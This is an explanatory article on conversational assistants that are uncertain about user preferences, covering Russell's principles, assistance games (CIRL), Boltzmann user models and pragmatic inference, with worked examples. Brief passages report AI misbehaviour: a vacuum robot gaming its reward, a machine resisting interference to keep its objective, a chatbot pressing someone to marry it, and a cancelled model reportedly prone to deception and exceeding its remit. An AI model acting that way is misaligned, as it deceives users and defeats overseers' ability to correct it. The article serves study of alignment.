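# Conversational assistants that are uncertain what people want: formal models and their computational limits

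## Why an assistant should be uncertain about what people want

A conversational assistant is a program that answers or acts on requests made in ordinary language. The best-known ones are chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text. People seldom state everything that matters to them in a request, so an assistant must guess at the rest. One line of AI research models this uncertainty explicitly, by giving the assistant the goal of serving the user's preferences without full knowledge of what they are.

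A user pastes in a letter to a landlord and types, "Can you clean this up?" The user may want the assistant to correct only the spelling, or may want a rewrite because the letter rambles. Suppose that six in ten people who send this request want proofreading and four in ten want a rewrite, and that each outcome has a score, using invented numbers. Doing the right job scores 10 points. An unwanted rewrite scores −10, because the user loses their own wording and may not notice until the letter has gone. Proofreading scores 2 if the user wanted a rewrite. Asking a clarifying question subtracts 1 point because it tries the user's patience.

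| What the assistant does | User wants proofreading (0.6) | User wants a rewrite (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreads | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Rewrites | −10 | 10 | −2 |
| Asks, then does the right job | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Suppose designers give a system the fixed objective of making letters as polished as possible. It will rewrite the letter every time, which is the wrong job for most of these users. It will never ask what the user wants, because no answer could change what counts as a good letter. An assistant that keeps both possibilities open can compare all three rows, and it asks. But if asking lowered the score by 4 points instead of 1, proofreading straight away would be the better choice.

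### The basic vocabulary

The points in the table are a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each outcome or action. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what a system does in every situation, such as "ask, then do what the user says". For choices that unfold over several steps, the standard model is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of the states the world can be in, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The best policy is the one with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r₀ is the reward at the first step. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods for finding a good policy from experience of rewards.

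In a plain Markov decision process, the decision-maker sees the whole state. The assistant with the letter sees only the text and the request, while the user's intent is a *hidden state*. Researchers write θ for the hidden quantity that determines what the user wants. Many papers also call the user the human, H, and the assistant the robot, R.

The assistant's *belief* is a probability distribution over θ. It is called the *prior* before any evidence arrives, here 0.6 and 0.4, and the *posterior* afterwards. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying each prior probability by the chance that a user with that intent would have produced the evidence, then rescaling the results to add up to one. Suppose the user adds, "I'm worried it sounds rude." If one in ten users who want proofreading would write that, and six in ten who want a rewrite, the products are 0.06 and 0.24, and the posterior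 is 0.2 for proofreading and 0.8 for rewriting. Rewriting now averages 6 points and proofreading 3.6. Asking a question is still worth 9, and it stays the best choice until the probability that the user wants a rewrite passes 0.95.

The figures of one in ten and six in ten form a small model of how people's behaviour depends on what they want. *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses such a model to infer the reward function behind observed behaviour, usually assuming that the person acts optimally or nearly so. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that a robot watching someone in the morning can infer that the person wants coffee, but should not come to want coffee itself. The paper therefore fixes the robot's objective as maximising the human's reward, and the robot uses observation to improve its estimate of that reward.

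Chatbot developers commonly use a different method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They start with a model that has learned to predict text, and people compare its answers and mark the better ones. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. They then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

### The case against fixed objectives

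The worry about machines that pursue the wrong goal well is older than most of AI. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued against the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people put in. He pointed to checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Machines also act faster than people can follow, so an operator may understand a mistake only after the damage is done. In Wiener's example, a factory owner programs a bottle plant for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

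Wiener concluded that when people cannot step in effectively once a machine has started, they must make certain in advance that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they truly want, and not "a colorful imitation of it". A wrong purpose does the most harm when nobody can correct it in time, which can happen even if people are able to stop the machine. The bottle-maker could have halted the line on any day, but did not know there was a reason to.

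King Midas has since become the standard example. He wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold and gets exactly that, including his food and drink. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add the example of a vacuum-cleaning robot that earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. Its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, forever. Midas misjudged what he wanted, whereas the robot's designers knew they wanted a clean floor but rewarded the act of cleaning, which usually goes with one. In a third example, from the Future of Life Institute, a household robot is asked for a high-protein dinner when there is no meat in the house, and it cooks the cat because the request left out that it shouldn't.

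Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the best-known advocate of uncertain assistants, thinks nobody can write an objective that fully captures what people want. *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask* (Quanta Magazine, 2020) explains his argument that people cannot list every goal, exception and caveat with the right weights, or even know what the right ones are. The problem gets worse as machines become more capable. According to Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022), a highly capable machine and people who specify their preferences imperfectly are enough to cause a catastrophe, even if the machine never spontaneously forms goals of its own. Such a machine would also have reason to resist interference, because interference threatens its stated objective.

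Most of this is thought experiment. The closest real-world case is social media, which Russell discusses in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. He argues that algorithms that select posts to maximise clicks do better by making people's clicking more predictable than by only matching their tastes, so the algorithms learn to manipulate people. The chapter's source for this effect is a magazine article that Russell co-wrote. The incentive is clear, but the size of the effect is less clear, and Russell says only that it "may be contributing" to polarisation.

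The argument fits chatbots less neatly than vacuum robots. Russell (2024) acknowledged this in his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, observing that language models learn to imitate people and do not optimise a fixed objective in the old sense. He thought this was worse, because people have goals, so a good imitator of people will probably acquire goals too and pursue them for itself. His example was the chatbot that tries to persuade someone to marry it. He inferred this from simplicity and gave no experimental evidence in the talk. The older argument still applies to chatbots through the prompt. Walsh (2026), in *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, applies the myth to a poorly thought-out instruction to an advanced AI, which puts the user in the king's position.

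### Russell's proposal

Russell calls the fixed-objective approach the "standard model": people supply the objective and the machine does the rest. In his account the mistake lies in a definition. AI took over from philosophy and economics the idea that to be intelligent is to act so as to achieve one's own objectives. That suits people, who are entitled to pursue their own ends. A machine has no such entitlement and should pursue ours, which it cannot read off directly. Russell therefore proposes three principles:

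1. The machine's sole aim is to realise human preferences as fully as it can.
2. At the outset it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of evidence about them.

The standard model is a special case that applies to the rare task whose objective people can state completely. Russell finds it odd that the field took so long to consider uncertainty about the objective. In the 1980s AI researchers accepted that a system could be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of its actions, yet most of them kept treating the objective as known, even for problems like recommending a medical treatment, where nobody gives the system a precise objective.

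Uncertainty about the reward function gives an assistant an advantage over a fixed objective only if the assistant can learn more about what the user wants. If it can't, it can average the possible reward functions, weighted by probability, and maximise the average, which is itself a fixed objective. Russell concedes this. In the example of the letter, if the user has gone offline and the letter must leave tonight, the assistant may as well replace its belief with the average, which is 6.8 for proofreading, and proofread. When more evidence can arrive, the assistant can do different things depending on what it learns, and all the advantage of the bottom row of the table comes from this. Russell therefore considers the main difference between the two models to be the flow of information about preferences from people to machines while the machine is running. An assistant that computes careful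 probabilities and then ignores everything the user says next is, in effect, back in the standard model.

A harder objection is that somebody has to choose the prior, which determines the intents the assistant considers possible. If an intent starts with probability zero, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever the evidence. Suppose the user with the letter meant "take out my bank details", but the designers left that intent off the list. No message from the user would then lead the assistant to consider it. Specifying a range of possible preferences is easier than specifying the one true set, but people can still get it wrong. Russell's chapter allows for this, since its guarantee that the assistant will not leave people worse off holds only under assumptions about the prior. That guarantee applies to the formal version of the proposal, the assistance game, in which user and assistant share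 one reward function that only the user knows.

Russell restated the position in October 2026, after OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that it was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to exceed its remit when pursuing a task, according to Jackson (2026) in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. "I think it's about time," Russell said of the decision in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

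According to InternetUA's Ukrainian account of that interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell regrets the word "alignment", which he says he first used in this sense in 2014. People take it to mean building machines that match us perfectly and know exactly what we want, a goal he calls unattainable. He also rejects the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to itself.

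This is closer to a restatement of Russell's view than a retreat from it. His second principle never required the machine to finish learning what people want, and a machine that wrongly treated that learning as complete would be a standard-model machine again. However, the cancelled model supports his diagnosis less than the timing suggests. A system pursuing a badly stated goal would be likely to deceive and overreach, but other faults in training could produce the same behavior, and the reported test results do not show which cause was responsible.

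### Three kinds of uncertainty

"Uncertain about what people want" can mean at least three things, and people often switch between them when arguing about alignment. Suppose the user in the landlord example said earlier that the boiler failed last week, but now asks the assistant to write that it has been broken for a month.

The assistant may be unsure of *this user's intent*, such as whether the user mistyped or decided to exaggerate. The user normally knows the answer, so a single question will usually settle it.

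The assistant may also be unsure *how preferences differ between users*. Some people would be glad that it noticed the discrepancy, and others would find the query intrusive. Data from many users can improve the starting guess about a new one, and would be the source of a prior like 0.6 and 0.4. But when an action affects several people, even perfect knowledge of what they want doesn't settle how much weight each should get. The landlord who will read the letter, for example, has interests too. Russell's chapter lists this among the open problems, along with how to compare the strength of different people's preferences. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* he is less concerned, replying that a plurality of values is "far from impossible to handle" and offering as a simple case a machine that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities. However, calculating that sum requires a common scale for comparing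 people's preferences, which the chapter leaves as an open problem.

Finally, an assistant can be uncertain about *what anyone should value*, such as whether it is wrong to exaggerate to a landlord who ignores honest complaints. The user may be sure of the answer but mistaken, and so may a large majority of users. Behaviour is evidence of what people prefer, but inferring what they ought to prefer requires a further moral premise. Russell's principles don't provide one, since they direct the machine to people's preferences as they are. He argues in Noema that real dilemmas have good arguments on both sides, and that machines could resolve most of them wrongly without catastrophe for humanity. That may well be true, but it does little to address the harm a wrong answer could do to individuals.

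The formal work mostly treats uncertainty about the individual user's intent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model one human, who knows θ from the start, and θ never changes. They mention groups of people with competing objectives only as an extension worth considering. Later papers that Russell cites allow for several users or for a user who does not yet know their own preferences. In his 2024 talk, Russell still counted the presence of many humans among the unsolved problems.

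## The assistance game

An assistance game has two players, a user and an assistant, who receive the same reward, but only the user knows what that reward depends on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined it in 2016 under the name *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), which many papers still use. The game turns Russell's three principles into a mathematical problem.

### The elements of the game

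The definition has eight elements. The right-hand column gives an example of each for the user who wants an assistant to clean up a letter to a landlord.

| Element | Meaning | In the letter example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The states of the world, which both players see | The current text, and whether the letter has gone |
| Aᴴ | The user's possible actions | Typing a message, editing, sending the letter |
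| Aᴿ | The assistant's possible actions | Proofreading, rewriting, asking |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions | How the text changes |
| Θ | The set of possible reward parameters θ | "Proofread" and "rewrite" |
| R | The reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ | 10, 2 or −10 points, and 1 point off for a question |
| P₀ | The prior over the first state and θ | The pasted letter, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 |
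| γ | The discount factor | How much less a good letter counts if it comes later |

The game starts with a first state and a θ drawn at random from the prior P₀. Only the user sees θ, but both players know the prior. At each step, both players observe the state and choose their actions, then see each other's action and receive the same reward. T determines the next state, and θ never changes. Θ can contain anything that specifies the user's goal. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) suggests that in a coding task, θ could be the set of tests that the finished program should pass.

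The assistant's policy can depend on everything that has happened so far, and the user's policy can depend on θ as well. An optimal pair of policies maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards, averaged over the prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair in which the assistant's actions depend only on the current state and its belief about θ, and the user's actions depend only on those two things and θ itself. The assistant can therefore forget the history once it has updated its belief. The user, however, has to keep track of the assistant's current belief, which is demanding for a person.

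### Why a shared reward makes teaching worthwhile

Because the user and the assistant share a reward, it can be worthwhile for the user to explain and the assistant to ask, even though the definition doesn't reward either action directly. What the user does now changes the assistant's belief, which affects what the assistant does later and how much reward the user receives. The user can therefore benefit from giving up a little reward now to be better understood. The assistant gets more reward when it has a better estimate of θ, so it gains by asking or watching whenever the information adds more reward than is lost in getting it.

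Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does not account for active teaching or learning, since it assumes that the person does the task as efficiently as possible, as if nobody were learning from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that making coffee efficiently is an inefficient way to teach a robot to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare supplies are. The robot might ask about the button with the steam symbol, or try making a cup under guidance even if the first results are undrinkable.

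The assistance game resembles what economists call the principal–agent problem, in which an employer designs incentives for an employee. The employee has desires of their own, but in the 2016 paper an artificial assistant does not. Misalignment then comes only from the assistant's missing information, since designers who could write down the right reward function could simply program it in. This is an assumption of the model, not a finding about trained systems. The assistant's objective is the user's reward from the start of the game, and the model does not explain how a developer could build such an assistant.

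Given that assumption, Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the assistant also has no incentive to deceive the user into approving of bad work, because its reward depends on θ and on what actually happened, while the user's approval is only evidence about θ.

### Paperclips and staples

The 2016 paper's main example is small enough to solve by hand. A user and an assistant make paperclips and staples. The user goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The assistant watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ points and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The assistant initially considers all values of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

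When the assistant moves, it will get no further evidence, so, as Russell conceded, it may as well replace its belief with an average. The reward is linear in θ, so the assistant needs only the mean of its belief, m. On average, making 90 paperclips earns 90m points and making 90 staples earns 90(1 − m), while making 50 of each earns 50 points whatever θ is. The assistant should make 50 of each when m is between 4/9 and 5/9, 90 paperclips when m is higher, and 90 staples when it is lower. Suppose the user makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, two paperclips when it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. An assistant that knows this rule and sees two staples will believe that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. It will then make 90 staples, which earn 75 points on average.

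A user who simply demonstrates earns as much as possible on their own turn. This user makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above, and would make one of each only at exactly 0.5, where all three options earn 1 point. An assistant that expects pure demonstration answers two staples with 90 staples, two paperclips with 90 paperclips, and one of each with 50 of each.

A user who can foresee those answers is really choosing between totals:

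- 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ) points
- 51 of each, worth 51 points
- 92 paperclips, worth 92θ points

The user should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and 51/92 (about 0.554). Below that range the first option is better, and above it the last is. At θ = 0.49, for example, making one of each earns 1 point on the user's turn instead of 1.02, a loss of 0.02. But that choice signals the assistant to make 50 of each, worth 50 points, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9, a gain of 4.1.

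The assistant has no reason to change its answers when it learns that the user is doing this. After one of each, the mean of its belief is still 0.5, and after two of a kind it is further from 0.5 than before. So each policy is a *best response* to the other, meaning that it earns the most possible against the other player's fixed policy. Pure demonstration is not a best response, because when the assistant expects demonstrations, the user could do better by doing something else.

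In this example, teaching does better than pure demonstration, but only slightly. Averaged over all values of θ, the two players earn 69.00 points with pure demonstration and 69.27 with teaching. If the user could simply tell the assistant θ, the players would earn 69.28, so teaching recovers nearly all of the 0.28 points that pure demonstration loses because the assistant doesn't know θ.

### What teaching is worth on a larger problem

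A simulated experiment in the same paper shows a much bigger difference. A user steers a robot around a grid, starting from the middle, while the assistant watches. The assistant then does the steering, starting from a random square. Each square's reward is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, which measure how close the square is to certain fixed points. Both players know where the points are, but only the user knows the weights, which make up θ. The experiment tested two kinds of user on each of 500 random sets of weights.

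The expert user collects as much reward as possible during the demonstration. The instructive user picks the path τ that maximises

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ(θ) − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) gives the feature totals along the path, so the first term is the path's reward. φ(θ) gives the totals the assistant would expect on average from someone with preferences θ. The second term penalises paths that would mislead the assistant, and η sets the weight of that penalty. In the paper's illustration, the expert goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the assistant learns little beyond where that area is. The instructive user visits both good areas.

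The measure of success is *regret*, the reward the assistant loses by acting on its estimate of θ instead of the true value. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) reports that with 3 features, average regret was 11.3 after an expert demonstration and 0.2 after an instructive one. With 10 features, it was 16.1 and 4.3. The estimate with 10 features was still poor after the instructive demonstration, as its distance from the true value fell only from 15.3 to 13.3. Teaching had mostly improved the parts of the estimate that affected where to go.

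The assistant in this experiment ran a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which did not account for the user's teaching. How well teaching worked depended on how competent the assistant assumed the user to be. Regret was lowest when it assumed a competent but fallible user. If it assumed the user steered at random, it learned nothing from any path. If it assumed the user was perfect, many values of θ predicted the same path, so the user could not show which one was correct.

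No people took part in the experiment, and the instructive user was a program with access to the assistant's method of inference. Regret also excludes any reward the user gave up while teaching. The experiment therefore measures how much good teaching could help the assistant, but it does not test whether people teach this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predict that experienced users will. If they are right, a system makes a false assumption about its users when it interprets every demonstration as the user simply doing the task rather than teaching.

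### Holding the user's behaviour fixed

Designers can choose the assistant's policy but not the user's. They can simplify the game by fixing a guess at the probability of each user action given the state and θ. The letter example uses such a guess for how often users with each intent would add that the letter sounds rude.

When the user's policy is fixed, the user becomes part of the assistant's environment, and the assistant is the only decision-maker left. It faces a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a Markov decision process in which part of the state is hidden, in this case θ. The user's actions are evidence about θ, and the fixed policy determines how strong that evidence is. Laidlaw and colleagues call this problem the *assistance POMDP*. Solving it gives the assistant's best response to that user, although exact solutions are feasible only for small problems.

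The simplification removes the user's ability to adapt. Hadfield-Menell illustrates this with a cooking game in which a user wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes). In each round, the user and the assistant can each prepare one ingredient or do nothing. Suppose the fixed user picks at random among the ingredients their dish needs. If that user starts with meat, the assistant has only a weak hint that they want a sandwich, because soup needs meat too. The assistant may soon have to guess which dish they want.

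In the full game, the user takes the assistant's reasoning into account. The assistant begins with meat, which both dishes need. A user who wants soup starts with tomatoes, and a user who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Doing nothing would waste a turn if the user were cooking alone, but here the assistant can infer from it which dish to make. Across versions of the game with different numbers of recipes, the optimal pair of policies always produced the right dish, while the assistant that treated its user as cooking in isolation failed up to half the time. Solving the full game produces this signalling, while a designer would have to know about it beforehand to write it into the fixed policy.

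### Learning and acting in one plan

An assistant facing a fixed user can still mix learning with acting, but many proposed systems separate the two. One module works out what the user wants, and a second acts on the result, possibly taking its uncertainty into account. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2020) called this arrangement reward learning and argued against it in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. Shah explained the argument in an interview on the podcast TalkRL.

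His main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, and a guess would probably be wrong. All three pies have the same crust, so the robot can make the crust now, wait for Alice to come home, ask about the filling and then finish the pie. This plan depends on an answer that the robot does not have yet but expects to get. A system that must finish learning before it starts to act cannot represent such a plan. Similarly, an assistant could correct the spelling in the letter to the landlord while it waits for the user to say whether they want a rewrite, because the spelling needs correcting in either case.

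Combining the two functions also improves the choice of questions. Shah imagines a household robot that only tries to learn θ. It asks when its owner likes to have dinner, which is sensible, then what colour they would paint the house, and eventually where they would prefer to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. Every answer reveals something about the owner's preferences, but only the part of the system that plans actions can predict that the Mars question will never matter. In a divided system, the part that chooses the questions has no access to that prediction.

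An integrated assistant can also learn from what people do while it is helping them. For example, a robot loading the dishwasher might see someone gathering ingredients for a pie and fetch the mixing bowl and egg beater. A reward learner would have to watch one whole baking session before it could help at the next.

Reward learning is a special case of assistance in which all the communication comes before all the action. It loses nothing on tasks that follow that order. Shah and colleagues also considered a compromise in which the two modules take turns, for example with ten steps of learning and then ten of acting. Shah said that this does not work because the modules still do not communicate with each other, however often they alternate.

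Shah notes two limits on the argument. It compares ideal agents to determine whether the best possible assistant would behave as people want, and doesn't address how to build one. It also covers only what a system does when it runs, regardless of how developers trained it. Training on human feedback could in principle produce either kind of system, so the argument does not by itself count against RLHF.

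### The game as a conversation

The early examples involve robots, grids and kitchens. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adapts the definition to assistants built on language models. In its *conversational assistance game*, a state consists of the condition of the outside world, such as a room or a codebase, and the history of the conversation. Players can act on the world or send messages. The six types of message are the user's requests, answers and corrections; the assistant's questions and "verbal actions" (such as answering the user's query); and messages that end the conversation. The players take turns, starting with the user.

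The reward parameter θ is now the user's intent, written out in ordinary language. This is a large change from a number between 0 and 1, since nobody can list every intent that a sentence might express. The reward splits into two parts:

R = G(s, θ) − C(aᵁ, aᴬ)

G is the goal reward, which depends on the intent and arrives only when the conversation ends. C is the cost of the user's and the assistant's actions during the conversation. It covers the effort of reading questions and writing answers, as well as the trouble of receiving the wrong help. Users can set these costs, and the assistant knows them. The definition requires that G never be negative. In the letter example, the −10 for an unwanted rewrite would violate this, but adding 10 to every outcome fixes it without changing which choice is best.

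G can take any value on a continuous scale, so an assistant can do well without identifying the intent exactly. A reply that serves several likely intents may be better than another question.

The definition also leaves open who can end the exchange. Earlier work on clarifying questions generally assumed that the conversation ends once the assistant answers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allow for that case, and also for a user who can look at the result and either correct it or stop. The difference can reverse the best choice. In the letter example, asking first was worth 9 points and proofreading straight away 6.8. Suppose now that the user can reply "no, I meant a rewrite", which takes 2 points off the outcome. If the assistant proofreads straight away, six users in ten are satisfied and get 10 points, while the other four correct it and get 8. The average is 9.2, so the assistant should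 proofread without asking. If a correction took off more than 2.5 points, asking would be better again.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues turn this game into an assistance POMDP by fixing a simple user policy. The user opens with a request and answers the assistant's questions. If the user decides when the conversation ends, they respond to each attempt by correcting it or closing the conversation. In the experiments, a language model plays this user, with the intent stated in its instructions. The user leaves all actions on the outside world to the assistant, which rules out cases where both are editing the same document. The resulting POMDP is still too hard to solve exactly, so their method, REVOIR, looks only a step or so ahead.

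### Policies that nobody agreed on

An optimal pair of policies requires both players to follow it, but a designer controls only one of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their optimal pair is the best the players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the user learns θ, and that finding it is not the same as solving the game. Their calculation treats both players as programmable, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality," although they suggest that the results might help in training people to be better teachers. They left open how two independent players could arrive at policies that fit each other, as a question for future work.

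How much damage this does depends on the game. It does little in the paperclip game, where the assistant gives the same answers whether it expects teaching or pure demonstration, so a user who has never thought about teaching loses 0.27 points on average. It does much more in the cooking game. There, the assistant takes a pause to mean that the user wants a sandwich, so a user who wants soup but unknowingly hesitates for a turn signals the wrong meal.

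There may also be several optimal pairs that are incompatible with each other. Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives an example in which the user first demonstrates a route across a map where lava doesn't matter. The assistant must later choose between a region with lava and one without, and users are as likely to favour lava as to avoid it. The user has two equally good routes for the demonstration. If the players agree that the first route means "lava is fine" and the second means "avoid it", the assistant will always choose correctly. The opposite convention is also optimal, but if the user follows one and the assistant the other, the assistant chooses the wrong region every time. With no convention, the assistant has to guess. This is also stable, because neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, although both would do better if they changed together.

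An assistant that practises with a copy of itself can still do badly with a human partner. In the TalkRL interview, Shah explained that this kind of training works well in competitive games because each copy learns to exploit the other's weaknesses. When the reward is shared, two copies that already earn the maximum reward together get no incentive to change, even if either would do badly with a human.

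A more promising idea is to let the players learn to coordinate over many rounds. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, studies repeated games in which the assistant sees only the human's actions. It compares the total reward with what the best pair of policies in hindsight would have earned, and gives the first efficient learning algorithms with proven guarantees for this setting. Because the guarantees cover the total over many rounds, they are less useful to someone who needs help with a single letter.

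The objection is less severe in conversation, because the user and assistant already share a language. Someone who types "rewrite it" relies on a convention that existed long before the game. The assistant can still be unsure how to interpret what people leave unsaid, such as whether a user who closes the window after a proofread was satisfied or gave up. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues partly allow for misreading by testing the assistant with a simulated user that differs from the assistant's own model of the user. Both are language models, however, and may well share habits that real users do not have.

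## How preferences are inferred from words and actions

To learn about θ from what a user does, an assistant needs a *user model*, which is an assumed probability for each thing the user might do or say, given the situation and θ. In the letter example, the user model was a pair of invented probabilities, one in ten and six in ten. Researchers usually derive such probabilities from a formula for how people choose.

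### One update, step by step

Suppose a user asks a question and may want either a brief answer or a thorough one. The assistant assigns each possibility a prior probability of 0.5. It then shows both answers, and the user picks the brief one.

The user model gives the chance of each pick under each intent. The usual choice is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which people tend to choose better options but sometimes make mistakes, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones:

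P(c | θ) = exp(β·r(c, θ)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′, θ))

Here c is the option the user chose, r(c, θ) is its worth to a user with reward parameters θ, and the sum runs over every available option c′. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the user picks the better option. At β = 0 the user picks at random, and when β is large the user almost always picks the best option. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the formula by assuming that a person's choices fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average and are otherwise as random as possible.

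Suppose a brief answer is worth 1 to a user who wants brevity and 0 to a user who wants thoroughness, and a thorough answer has the opposite values. At β = 2, a user who wants brevity picks the brief answer with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. A user who wants thoroughness picks the brief answer by mistake with probability of about 0.12.

Once the assistant has observed the pick, Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

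P(θ | c) = P(c | θ)·P(θ) / Σ P(c | θ′)·P(θ′)

Multiplying each likelihood by its prior gives 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.44 for brevity and 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06 for thoroughness. Rescaling these products to add up to one gives a posterior of 0.88 for brevity. This becomes the prior for the next observation, and if the user picks a brief answer again, the probability of brevity rises to 0.98.

### How much of the confidence comes from β

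At β = 0.5, the same first pick gives a posterior of only 0.62. The difference comes entirely from the designer's assumption about how error-prone people are. Each pick of a brief answer multiplies the odds in favour of brevity by e^β, so an assistant that assumes β = 0.5 needs four picks to become as confident as one that assumes β = 2 becomes after a single pick. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so β has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards.

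If the user chooses with β = 0.5 and the assistant assumes 2, the assistant will be 88% sure after one pick but right only 62% of the time. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. If a person makes no mistakes, the true reward function remains among the best explanations of their choices whatever β the assistant assumes, so too low a value mainly makes the assistant slow to commit. But when a person does make a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. The researchers therefore recommend guessing low when in doubt.

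A better option is to measure β, for example by giving people a known goal and seeing how well they pursue it. Ghosal and colleagues tried this with seven people, who steered through a grid with deliberately slippery controls and also compared pairs of routes. Fitting β to each kind of feedback improved what the system learned from the steering but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The sample was very small, but the result suggests that a system should not use one value of β for everything a user does.

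β can also be too low. The assistant in the navigation experiment by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did best with an intermediate value, and the brief and thorough answers show why. Imagine two users who both prefer brevity, one mildly (the brief answer is worth 1 point more) and one strongly (4 points more). The difference matters when brevity has to compete with something else, such as completeness. Now suppose a user picks the brief answer ten times running. How strongly that favours the second description over the first depends on β:

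| Assumed β | Odds in favour of a strong preference after ten picks |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 1 | 19 to 1 |
| 5 | 1.1 to 1 |

With β close to zero, ten picks of the brief answer in a row are a coincidence under either description. With a high β, both users would almost certainly pick the brief answer every time. Occasional mistakes, or their absence, show how much the user cares only when β is between these extremes. In the navigation experiment, the intermediate value helped because it let the user's path distinguish between values of θ. It did not match the user's true error rate, since the program that played the user made no random mistakes.

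### Literal and pragmatic reading

So far the user has picked an answer only because they wanted it, but people choose their words by considering how the listener will interpret them. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example. If Alice says she ate some of the cookies, her sentence is literally true even if she ate them all, but Bob concludes that some are left because otherwise she would have said "all".

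A *literal* assistant considers only which intents fit the message. A *pragmatic* assistant also considers why the user chose that message over the others available. A *pedagogic* user chooses messages or actions with the assistant's interpretation in mind. When the evidence consists of actions, a literal assistant assumes the user is simply doing the task.

Suppose the user in the letter example is equally likely to want proofreading or a rewrite, and can type either "fix the spelling" or "rewrite it". "Fix the spelling" fits both intents, because someone who wants a rewrite also wants correct spelling, while "rewrite it" fits only a rewrite.

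A literal assistant that reads "fix the spelling" gives proofreading and rewriting a probability of 0.5 each. A user who wants a rewrite chooses each message in proportion to the probability that a literal assistant would then give to that intent. This probability is 0.5 for "fix the spelling" and 1 for "rewrite it", so the user types "fix the spelling" one time in three. A user who wants proofreading types it every time. A pragmatic assistant that accounts for these choices gives proofreading a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 0.75. If the user anticipates that reading as well, the probability rises to 0.83 in the next round and 0.875 in the one after, and it approaches 1 with further rounds.

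Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, built this kind of reasoning into the assistance game. Their user does not care about the assistant's belief for its own sake, but a better-informed assistant is more helpful. Three equations define the solution, with b for the assistant's current belief, b′ for its next one and s′ for the next state:

P(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ, θ) ∝ exp(β·Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ))

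b′(θ) ∝ P(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ, θ)·b(θ)

Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) = r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ·E[Q(s′, b′, next actions; θ)]

∝ means "in proportion to", and Q is the total reward the user and assistant can expect from this point on. The first equation is the Boltzmann formula, except that the user now weighs how each action will affect the assistant's later help. The second is Bayes' rule, and the third adds the immediate reward to the expected future reward, E. The assistant chooses the action with the highest average Q under its belief. The equations are circular because Q and the next belief depend on each other. Fisac and colleagues therefore work backwards from the end of the task, and at each step look for a way for the user to act and a way for the assistant to interpret those actions that are consistent with each other. They assume the user sees the assistant's move first and can estimate what it believes.

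A test of the method used a simulated kitchen with four possible recipes, and the robot did not know which one the user wanted. In the comparison condition, the user ignored the robot's inferences and the robot interpreted every action literally.

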